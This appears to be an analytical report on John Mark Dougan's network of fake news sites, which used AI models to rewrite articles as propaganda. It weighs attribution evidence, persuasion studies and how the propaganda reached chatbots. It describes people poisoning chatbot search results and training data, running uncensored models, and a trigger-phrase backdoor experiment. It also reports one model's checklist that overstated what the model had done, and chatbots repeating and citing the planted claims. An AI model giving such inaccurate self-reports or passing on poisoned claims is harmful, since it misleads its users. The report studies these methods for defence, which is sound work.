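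Most of the sites used Cloudflare, a service that hides a server's real address from visitors. The analysts still found one of the hidden servers, on a Moscow telephone company's network. The server displayed the title "The Boston Times" and had earlier carried the name of a fake BBC site. That site attacked Mike Wendling, a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan and DCWeekly in December 2023.

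All this makes it very unlikely that the sites had separate operators. It was less clear who directed them. Recorded Future judged in May 2024 that someone was very likely running the network from Russia, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the Russian government supported or oversaw it.

Dougan gave inconsistent answers about his role in the sites. In March 2024 he published a reply to the *New York Times* on DCWeekly, saying he owned the newly registered sites and denying that they were part of a Russian operation. By May he was telling the paper that he did not operate them, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

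The posting times suggested automation, since most of the sites followed a similar daily pattern, with new uploads every 60 minutes. By March 2024 the sites held more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly. The schedule is another possible source of the figure of 43,000 articles a month in Dougan's prompt, since sixty sites each publishing one article an hour would produce 43,200 in 30 days.

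### What the site counts measure

NewsGuard counted 167 sites in the same month that Recorded Future described twelve. The totals differ because Recorded Future listed only sites that shared a certificate, tracker or server with ones it already knew, while NewsGuard counted every site it could tie to Dougan. The *New York Times* figure of more than 160, which Nieman Lab quoted, is probably not a separate count, because the newspaper was drawing on NewsGuard's report.

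Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports over 300 sites created between January and September 2025. Of these, 141 were aimed at France, 94 at Germany's federal election, 35 at the United States and two at Canada. The others included a fake site for Armenia's Green Party and a supposed fact-checking organisation, Truefact, which published in languages new to the network, including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

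The total overstates the number of separate sites. From March 2025 the operators created mirrors, which are copies of one site at an address belonging to another, to keep the content available if the original went offline. More than a quarter of the French addresses on Recorded Future's list are mirrors, and leaving them out would bring the total to about 260. The total also includes sites created at different times during the year, and some may have closed before others opened.

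The campaign made little use of many of the sites. The operators registered all 35 American addresses on January 29, 2025, and ran them on one server. The sites had local-sounding names like Silver City News, but they mostly rewrote national and international stories, with a focus on Russia and Ukraine. By September, only six had carried one of the campaign's invented stories or appeared on social media. A large number of new sites shows preparation more than activity, because Recorded Future thinks the operators register sites in batches and leave them idle, or fill them with AI-written news, until they need one for a planted story.

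The best technical link between the new sites and Dougan is Truefact. One of its addresses was on the same server as the American sites. Another was on a Russian server that also hosted Dougan's personal projects and Clear Story, the site that had shared a certificate with DCWeekly. Other people's websites would not normally be on a server with Dougan's own projects. Several Truefact pages also still displayed "The World Times", the placeholder name in a commercial website template, but this proves little because anyone can buy the template.

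The choice of targets is also consistent with Dougan's involvement. In March 2025, Clear Story accused Zelensky of paying journalists to attack Donald Trump and named Catherine Belton of the *Washington Post* as a key figure in the scheme. Five months earlier, Belton had reported on Dougan's work with Russian military intelligence.

The clearest figure for 2026 comes from the leaked dashboard that Raw Story described, which listed 45 sites. The dashboard covers only the sites that one program managed, so the drop from 300 doesn't show that the network shrank.

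### Instructions left in the articles

Language models often add a remark to the user before or after the text they write. If a program publishes the whole answer without checking it, the remark becomes part of the article.

In 2024, Recorded Future found the same instruction in more than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics. The instruction was for the model to rewrite French news stories from a conservative standpoint, against Emmanuel Macron's liberal policies. A remark in another article listed Republicans, Trump and Russia among those to present favourably, and Democrats, Joe Biden and big corporations among those to present badly. An instruction like this shows that somebody planned the slant, whereas a slanted article alone could come from a biased writer. Some image files had Russian names that matched headlines in the Moscow newspaper *Gazeta*, which showed where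 the stories came from.

Such leftover text seldom shows which model produced it. In 2024, Recorded Future thought the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models, and the *New York Times* passage in Nieman Lab mentions ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. By September 2025, Recorded Future had concluded that the operators were running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on their own servers, as the *Washington Post* had already reported.

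Several clues supported this conclusion. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an uncensored Llama. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In March, a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with privately run models, appeared at an address tied to him. He also showed French television code that called Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer.

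The evidence for private servers is stronger than the evidence for Llama. Open WebUI and Ollama work with many models, including Qwen. An article from February 2025 gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as January 2023. That was close to the March 2023 cutoff Recorded Future gives for Llama, but a model's output about its own cutoff is often wrong. Recorded Future picked Dolphin and Lexi as likely versions partly because they were the most popular uncensored ones.

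Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following other instructions. The operators' program needed answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read, but the model sometimes replied that it did not understand the request. Some of these replies appeared online as news. Claude would probably have made fewer such mistakes, which gives Dougan a practical reason for switching to it.

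### A test on French articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied the French side of the operation. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 fake news sites that Recorded Future and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, had brought to light. For comparison, they used 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from twelve sources supplied by the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

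Both sets run from December 2024 to December 2025, so the study can't show which models Dougan used in 2026. The researchers also assumed that the sites belonged to Storm-1516 and CopyCop. They saved what they could while the sites were going offline, so their 2,646 articles are neither a random sample nor a measure of total output.

Outside researchers used a language model to search for leftover instructions and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. The search flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its own task. Another 81, mostly on one site, contained its claims to be some kind of expert, and 42 contained stray English.

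Nobody checked these results against a human reading, and some of the English is doubtful evidence. For example, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email could have come from the website rather than the model, because it is standard wording in WordPress, the software behind many of these sites.

The best find was a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The model had output a list of ten instructions, marking whether it had followed each one. They included rewriting the story in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and speaking well of Vladimir Putin.

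Its report was too generous in claiming that the article directly condemned Zelensky. The article only remarks that his statements sometimes seem to contradict his promises. It also rejects conspiracy theories and calls for balance, alongside praise for Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision". The checklist is strong evidence of what the operators wanted, although the text they got did not always match it.

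The full checklist appears in only one article, so Icard and colleagues looked for its effects across the whole collection. Quotations made up 11% of sentences in the fake articles on average, compared with 32% in the newspapers, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. The fake articles were also more negative, especially towards the end. Propaganda written by people might differ from the newspapers in the same ways, but the study had no such articles for comparison.

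Repeated text is also weak evidence of AI use. Nearly 10% of the fake articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. An editor can recycle text this heavily without AI.

The fake articles were also short, averaging 250 tokens. If Dougan's American articles were that short, generating the text would account for even less of his 53 cents an article.

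### Can the text identify the model?

Icard and colleagues tested the Llama attribution with RAIDAR, a detection method based on rewriting. A model asked to improve a text tends to change it less if a model wrote it than if a person did. If Llama wrote the propaganda, it should therefore make fewer changes to the fake articles than to the newspaper ones.

Seven models rewrote every article seven times, following slightly different requests such as "Polish this text in French". The researchers then counted the single-character changes needed to turn the original into the rewrite, divided that number by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a score. A higher score means fewer changes. If 200 characters out of 1,000 changed, the score was 0.8.

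| Rewriting model | Suspected beforehand? | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Fake |
| Dolphin (based on Llama 3) | Yes | Fake |
| Lexi (based on Llama 3) | Yes | Fake |
| Mistral 7B | No | Fake, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr (based on Mistral) | No | Fake |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | Newspaper |

All three Llama models behaved as predicted, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, which nobody had suspected. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators probably used Llama and may have used Mistral as well. The test may instead have detected something common to most machine-written French. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test French news articles generated by known models, including some outside the Llama and Mistral families. If Llama also made few changes to articles by Claude, its result on the fake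 articles would be weak evidence of which model wrote them.

The result for Qwen doesn't conflict with the leak. The researchers tested a small model from 2024, and Alibaba has released many others since. The difference would also have met the usual threshold for significance, but it missed the stricter one the researchers used because running seven tests raises the chance of a false positive. They did not test Claude.

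*Propaganda Forensics* doesn't report how often its method would misclassify a human-written article as machine-written, or the reverse. It reports a probability far below one in a billion that the overall difference between the two sets is due to chance. But with about 5,000 articles, even a small difference can produce a probability that low.

Averaged over the seven models, the difference between the fake and newspaper articles accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. The published statistics roughly imply that, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fake article would score higher than a randomly chosen newspaper article about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the models may do better alone, but the average result is far too weak to prove that a particular article came from a particular model. The leftover instructions are much better evidence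 of AI use.

### How the findings compare with the leak

Outside researchers correctly identified Dougan as the sites' operator. They had linked him to the sites through servers and trackers, and the hackers later found the article generator and its dashboard on his computers.

Outside researchers were also right about Dougan's backers, though little of their evidence came from the websites. The link to military intelligence came mainly from Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service and reviewed by the *Washington Post* (Dissent, 2024, *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*). France's defence and security secretariat, the SGDSN, also devoted part of its report on Storm-1516 to Korovin and considered it possible that a Russian intelligence service coordinated the campaign. The proofs of payment that Hock describes came from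 Dougan's own machines, so if nobody altered them, they independently support the earlier reporting on the Center.

The outside research did not reveal what the operation cost or how badly Dougan was getting on with his superiors. In September 2025, Recorded Future described a network with growing international ambitions. Six months later, according to Lyndell, Dougan was broke and threatening to leave for Belarus. Registering another hundred sites is cheap, so growth in their number is weak evidence that a sponsor is still interested.

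The dashboard in the 2026 leak probably covers only part of what Dougan published. It had produced just over 20,000 articles across 45 sites, but Recorded Future had already found 19,000 on about a dozen sites by March 2024. The American and Truefact addresses on Recorded Future's 2025 lists also total 45. This may be a coincidence, but anyone with the archive could check by comparing the names.

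The clearest conflict between the leak and the outside research is over which models Dougan used. Recorded Future wrote in 2025 that the operators were very likely running their own models instead of paying for commercial ones, but the leak shows Dougan using Claude. Recorded Future relied partly on what Dougan chose to say and show in public. Its method was also more likely to detect weak or self-hosted models, because a model that follows instructions well leaves fewer remarks in the articles, and a commercially hosted one leaves no private server to find. The dates of the prompts to Claude would show whether Recorded Future's account was already incomplete when it was published.

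## Whether the articles reached and persuaded readers

The leaked figures count articles and don't measure how many people read them or were persuaded by them. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts, published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Dougan's figure of 43,000 articles a month is ten times that rate. The agency's posts still reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Yet research on foreign influence campaigns has found no change in political attitudes or voting, according to *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026).

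### DCWeekly before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to Dougan's case. It compares articles from DCWeekly, the supposed guide to Washington politics, before and after its operators adopted AI. The researchers, from Clemson University, had identified the operation and downloaded almost everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

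Until September 20, 2023, DCWeekly's operators copied stories from other outlets, mainly RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit, and sometimes replaced the outlet's name with their own site's. After that date the wording was new, though the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched stories that other outlets had run the same day. One of the first rewritten articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Because the change was sudden, the researchers could compare the site with and without AI.

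Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had published much less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the figure cautious.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. Copying a story takes less effort than having a model rewrite it, so the operators could have published in bulk without AI. They may also have had more money or staff from September, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out such changes. The site averaged 94 articles a day over the eight months, for a total slightly above the roughly 20,000 that the leaked dashboard shows for 45 sites. Bulk publishing on Dougan's sites therefore did not begin with Claude or Qwen.

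Rewriting did let the operators hide where their articles came from and choose the slant. Readers could no longer find the original by searching for a sentence from the copy. The operators could also draw on Fox News and on Russian state media, which the model translated, instead of relying on a few outlets that already had the tone they wanted. They also used AI to pick stories. In one leaked note, a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency received an importance score of 75 because it might affect public trust in government.

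Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. They used a statistical model to describe each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the mixture's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share. Entropy is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase, although they describe the new figure as almost twice as high.

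This calculation measures the mix of subjects within each article rather than across the site, so a site with one article on each of 28 subjects would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of variety, and so is a separate test in which a language model scored articles for particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, which Hamas attacked on October 7. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39, even though the site claimed to cover Washington. The operators may not have planned the new mix, since it could have resulted from the change of sources.

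### The survey experiment

To test whether AI had made the articles less convincing, the researchers randomly picked ten from each period, all about the war in Ukraine to keep the subject the same. They recruited 892 American adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the sample by age, gender and political affiliation. They dropped eight people who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, which left 880. After reading an article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website.

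Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI versions, but the difference could be due to chance. Their credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a twentieth of a point on the original five-point scale.

The copied articles came from outlets that employ professional partisan writers, so GPT-3 roughly matched their work. But the survey used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Claude and recent versions of Qwen write far better than GPT-3, so Dougan's later articles may have been more convincing to anyone who read them. The survey can't show how many people did, because it paid people to read the articles and the researchers had no visitor figures for DCWeekly.

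### What other experiments found

The Clemson survey largely repeated the method of *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read a real article from a foreign covert campaign and 43.5% among those who read an article by GPT-3.

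Dougan's system could also expose people to one claim in many different wordings. People tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes an experiment on this with 1,200 Americans. Some saw identical copies of messages from disinformation campaigns, and others saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Only the paraphrases made people more likely to think that others believed the campaign's story. The two groups differed little on most other measures. Rewording may therefore help to fake a consensus, but only among people who see several versions.

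A 19-point effect would be enormous in a real campaign, but even if Dougan's articles were that persuasive, one with 20 readers would win over only about four of them. The real effect is likely to be smaller. Survey participants are paid to read to the end, and researchers discard those who rush, whereas a visitor to an unfamiliar website may leave after the headline. Participants also answer right after reading, before they have seen a denial or forgotten the details.

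The audience also differs. Most people who reach a site like DCWeekly follow a link from someone they already agree with, so they may believe the claim before they arrive. A representative survey sample includes many more people who could be persuaded. But a survey leaves out the influence of the person who shares the link. A story shared several times by a trusted commentator could be more convincing than the same text in a questionnaire.

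### The audience for the planted stories

There is much better evidence that people saw Storm-1516's invented scandals. Warren and colleagues studied 11 from July 2023 to December 2024, all about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky together with a word like "Bugatti" or "Cartier" before the stories appeared, so the researchers could track each story by counting posts on X that contained both. They then measured how far the number of posts in the weeks after each story rose above the average for the four weeks before it.

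| Share of all posts or searches about Zelensky | Normal level | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | No clear change |
| X posts accusing him of corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

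X users published about 75,000 posts a day that named Zelensky or his wife, so 7.6% of an average week would be roughly 40,000 posts. Some of those must have mocked or debunked the story. For the second row, the researchers therefore had a language model sort 40,000 randomly chosen posts into allegations of corruption, rebuttals and posts on other matters. Its labels matched those of human coders for 73% of a test sample. Allegations outnumbered rebuttals by more than 27 to 1, even though fact-checkers had answered nearly every story, often quickly.

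Posts alleging corruption rose almost as much as posts about the invented purchases, so people were adding to the existing talk of corruption rather than swapping one allegation for another. But the effect was brief, and averaged over the full 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption from roughly 10% to 11%.

Those 11 stories may not be typical. They make up 17% of the campaign's known output in that period, and the researchers might have missed fakes that nobody shared. Warren and colleagues suggest that the campaign could have held 7 to 10% of the conversation on its chosen subjects throughout, but only if its other stories did as well as the Bugatti story. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill worked on both of the main studies, and they told PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, that they were the first to identify the campaign. Their data are public, so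 others can repeat the analysis.

In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says that any marketing company would celebrate a share of conversation this large. That share doesn't show whether the articles persuaded anyone, but Linvill argues that Storm-1516 isn't trying to change what people believe. If politicians see their supporters talking constantly about Ukrainian corruption, they may turn against aid even if few voters have changed their minds.

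Some evidence supports the first half of that argument. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the story about Zelensky's yachts and used it to attack funding for Ukraine. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated another of the campaign's fakes. It is harder to tell whether such stories changed a vote, because politicians also repeat claims that suit positions they already hold. Warren and colleagues note that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats, and acknowledge that the cause is hard to establish. Republican leaders were also publicly criticising the aid over the same years.

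### Paid influencers and staged videos

The websites were only one part of how these stories spread. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* follows one story from a video in which a woman posed as an intern at the jeweller's New York shop. Small websites and social media accounts repeated her story, hiding its origin, before larger accounts and real news outlets picked it up and millions of people saw it. PolitiFact reports that other videos in the campaign also used actors.

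Researchers disagree about who spreads the stories. NewsGuard says the campaign uses both automated accounts and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, the French agency, examined 77 stories, found no widespread use of bots, and concluded that the campaign relied mainly on paying influencers with large existing followings. Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers, where bots are most common, and the effect was as large or larger. The Google searches also suggest that real people were involved, since a bot doesn't need to look up a video to repost it.

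Views were concentrated in a few posts. In November 2025 the campaign published a fake video, in the style of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, about $14 million in cash that investigators had supposedly found. The video had 4 million views across 4,300 posts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). A single post got 1.8 million views in one day. If the 4 million includes that post's views, the other posts averaged about 500 each.

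These numbers overstate how many people paid attention, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. The same caution applies to the Kyiv Independent's figure of 12 million X users reached by the Bugatti story, and to the millions reported in DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), which examines 45 campaigns against Armenia. Still, the 43,000 articles in Dougan's prompt would need an average of 93 readers each to match the views of the cash video alone.

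### What the routine articles were for

This audience evidence doesn't cover the routine rewrites, which made up nearly all of what Dougan's system published. Wack and colleagues think the rewrites mainly served as a backdrop to the planted stories, more than a dozen of which DCWeekly helped spread. Recorded Future similarly describes the newer sites as infrastructure. Some sites added to the disguise by using the names of defunct newspapers, such as the Chicago Chronicle, which stopped publishing in 1907.

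The operators may have had the model score incoming stories because they wanted people to read the routine news as well, or simply because a convincing imitation of a newspaper needs some way to choose important stories to lead with.

A backdrop for planted stories needs far fewer than 43,000 articles a month, though. Someone who follows a link to a planted story sees that page and perhaps a front page with a few dozen headlines. Ten new articles a day on each site, about a third of what Dougan's stated rate implies, would keep the front page looking fresh. He may have let the program run because extra articles cost little, or because he wanted a large number to show a sponsor. He may also have hoped that search engines would bring in readers who were looking for something else.

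It isn't certain that routine articles make the planted stories more believable. In the Clemson survey, participants judged the website after reading articles about Ukraine, not after seeing a planted scandal among routine news. A direct test would show some people an invented story on a full site and others the same story on a nearly empty one. If both groups believed it equally, the routine articles would be adding little credibility. That result would not be surprising for stories that spread on X, where many people watch the video and never open the link.

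### Cheap volume and scarce attention

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

One view is that publishing many articles matters even if each has few readers. The small audiences can add up to a large one, and repeated claims can seem more widely accepted than they are. When text is easy to produce, websites are also easy to replace. After the BBC exposed DCWeekly, the operators quickly put up several similar sites and went on publishing invented stories. With a model to translate and rewrite, they could do the same for another country without hiring people who knew the language. A platform or hosting company would then achieve very little by taking down one site.

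The opposing view is that getting people to read propaganda was always harder than writing it, because people already have far more to read than they have time for. A Russia-linked operation recently used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute, with papers, an index and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear. Its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. CyberScoop quoted Meta's analysts as saying they had not seen fake news outlets run by Doppelganger, a separate Russian campaign, "get much amplification by authentic audiences".

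Prices suggest that an audience was scarcer than articles. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report about a pro-Trump influencer who said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video of voter fraud. At 53 cents an article, $100 would have bought about 190 of Dougan's articles. His supposed monthly budget of $23,000 would have paid for 230 posts like the influencer's. One influencer's fee may not be typical, but a post to an existing following is likely to reach more people than 190 articles on sites that hardly anyone has heard of.

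For the routine articles, the evidence favours the second view. The campaign's measurable successes came from a few sensational stories that influencers promoted. Each story's effect faded within weeks, so the campaign had to keep producing new ones, but fewer than one a week was enough in 2023 and 2024, and a single writer could have kept up that pace. According to Meduza, the campaign produced fakes at twice the rate in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Another such rise would worry Ukraine's supporters more than another 20,000 rewrites. AI can also contribute to these fakes by making videos and forged documents, but Dougan's article count doesn't measure that work.

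The first view is stronger on how easily a campaign can start again. Operators used to replace a site by copying stories that anyone could trace, but now they can run a program instead. This helps a campaign survive exposure, though it does not bring the new site any readers.

Dougan may have better readership figures than any of the researchers. The visitor counter on his early sites would normally have recorded how many people opened each page, how long they stayed and which link brought them there. If the hackers copied its database, anyone with the archive could compare readership of the planted and routine stories and see whether people moved between them. The counter would not have counted people who read the text in a chatbot's answer without visiting the site.

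## Whether the articles reached AI chatbots

A chatbot that finds a page on one of Dougan's sites can repeat its claims to people who never visit the site. In January 2025, Dougan told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

NewsGuard says the remark foreshadowed a strategy of flooding the web with propaganda for chatbots to find. But Dougan may have been thinking of models of his own, since he said that month that he had asked the news agency TASS for articles to train models on. NewsGuard had also reported seven months earlier that chatbots were repeating his stories, so he may have been claiming credit for an effect he had read about.

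### Two routes into an answer

An article can influence a chatbot through the chatbot's training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, filter it, remove duplicates and train a model to predict what comes next. An article has to be collected and kept through the filtering and removal of duplicates, and it can only affect models trained after its publication. Any effect may last as long as people use the model.

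The other route is web search. The chatbot turns a user's question into a search query, and the software adds text from some of the results to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A new article can appear in answers as soon as the search engine has found it, but it stops appearing if the site closes or the company blocks it. Invented news stories mostly reach chatbots this way, since they are usually newer than the model's training data.

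Press coverage often confuses chatbots' training data with the pages they find by searching. In March 2025 NewsGuard accused a Russian network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning those pages, but Meduza (2025) quoted the passage under a headline about training data.

### Did Dougan write for machines?

The reported contents of the leak do not show that Dougan aimed the articles at chatbots. Hock describes fake news websites, manipulated videos and influencers used around elections, which suggests an audience of voters. Dougan's rule that the text should sound human is also consistent with writing for people, though it might help a site get past search engines that try to filter out mass-produced pages.

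The number of articles is also ambiguous evidence, because both someone writing for machines and someone hoping to impress a sponsor would want a large number.

The archive might still contain better evidence. If Dougan was aiming at chatbots, he would probably have tested some of them by asking about his own stories, or mentioned the idea when asking Korovin for money. Even if he wasn't, his server logs should show which AI companies collected his pages and what they took, because the programs they use normally identify themselves by name.

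### The 2024 test of Dougan's stories

The most direct evidence is now more than two years old. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 19 false stories from Dougan's network. NewsGuard gave each chatbot 57 prompts, three per story. Of the 570 answers, 152 repeated the false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer and 389 contained no misinformation. NewsGuard's figure of 32% combines the first two groups; the first group alone is 27%.

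Some chatbots cited Dougan's fake local newspapers as reliable sources, which is good evidence that his pages had reached them. The evidence is weaker when a chatbot repeated a false claim without citing a source, because the claim may have been in the question. Claude could not search the web until March 2025, so any of these stories it repeated in 2024 came from its training data or the prompt.

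Companies have since replaced all the models in that test, so the 32% figure does not describe current chatbots. NewsGuard also tested chatbots only on invented scandals, not on the routine rewrites that made up most of Dougan's output.

### The Pravda network

Most later research concerns the Pravda network, a separate Russian operation that began in April 2022. Its sites mainly copy material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. By March 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that it published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The group argued that the network was meant to influence chatbots more than human readers, and called the technique "LLM grooming".

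That month, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The result is close to that for Dougan's stories, but it concerns different sites and claims, so it cannot show that chatbots were still repeating his stories in 2025.

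The Pravda network is also much larger, with 6.3 million articles in 2025 by NewsGuard's count. If Dougan had kept up his stated rate of 43,000 a month for a year, he would have published about a twelfth of that. Even if flooding the web works for the Pravda network, it may not work at his scale.

### Pravda pages in training data

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, counted the archive's pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's operators make its pages easier to collect by publishing a list of them for crawlers, the programs that gather web pages.

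That is a steep rise, but 40,000 pages would still be only about one in 50,000 of a monthly Common Crawl release, which contains about 2 billion pages. Their share would be far higher among pages on a subject that few other sites cover.

An archived page may never end up in a model. DFRLab could not test this for the Pravda articles, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, ended in December 2023, before most of them were published. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model completed an RT article from January 2023 about American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model did not reproduce articles from a site run by the Doppelganger campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly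 10,000 of the site's pages.

The biolab story, which Dougan had also promoted, did get into a model, though in RT's words. But a model that can complete the article from its opening sentence can still produce a rebuttal when somebody asks whether the story is true.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future answers about Russian foreign policy, and that only a full retraining can remove such material from a model. Its evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It cites an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a much narrower effect than making them repeat a new account of the war. Training data can also help counter propaganda. Morgan Wack, who led the DCWeekly study, and other researchers have found that including fact-checking articles in the data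 may greatly improve a model's answers.

DFRLab did not count pages from Dougan's sites. Anyone could count them, because Common Crawl's index is public and the leaked dashboard lists 45 sites. Many of his French sites ran on WordPress, which normally sends an article's full text to any visitor, so a crawler could easily have read the articles.

### Claude in spring 2026

Claude usually did best in NewsGuard's audits, but its results worsened in 2026. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Claude in late April on 20 recent false claims, ten from Russian sources and ten from Iranian state media or pro-Iran sources. They wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request a propagandist might make.

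| Type of prompt | Pro-Kremlin claims repeated | Pro-Iran claims repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or leading question | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Propagandist's request | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude cited RT and three Pravda sites for the pro-Kremlin claims. In one answer, it agreed that 450 Ukrainians died every month trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid the draft, although Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all the country's borders in four years. Claude linked to a Pravda site and to an RT article that reported 45 deaths in the river, a figure that was accurate when RT published it.

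Marchl and colleagues call the change a sharp increase, but 20 answers are too few to establish one. In May 2025, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers on claims from the Pravda network. At that rate, three or more false answers in 20 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The change in sources is better evidence of a difference, because in seven earlier audits Claude had cited Pravda sites in support of a falsehood only twice.

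Reporting on the network may have contributed to this. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that search engines tend to rank a site higher when many pages link to it, even if those pages call it propaganda.

NewsGuard also has a stake in these findings. It works with AI companies on the problem it measures, and its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) promotes filters as a solution. Independent tests therefore deserve extra weight, though NewsGuard's stake is no reason to reject its numbers.

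### Data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate than NewsGuard had reported a month earlier. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in April 2025, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern to allow for random variation. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim.

They attribute most references to Pravda sites to data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search mostly finds propaganda. Their prompts let them test this. Three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and another five matched very specific claims in Pravda articles, involving names or places too obscure for anyone to have checked.

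Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%. Fourteen of these were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the other obscure prompts. None were responses to prompts about well-known falsehoods. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but a third of the others presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it undeserved credibility.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study is small, however. It tested 13 prompts on one day and did not include Claude.

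The data-void explanation also doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have covered something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids are artificial, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The disagreement is about how often this affects ordinary users, who seldom ask about an obscure falsehood unless they have already seen it.

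### How the questions change the result

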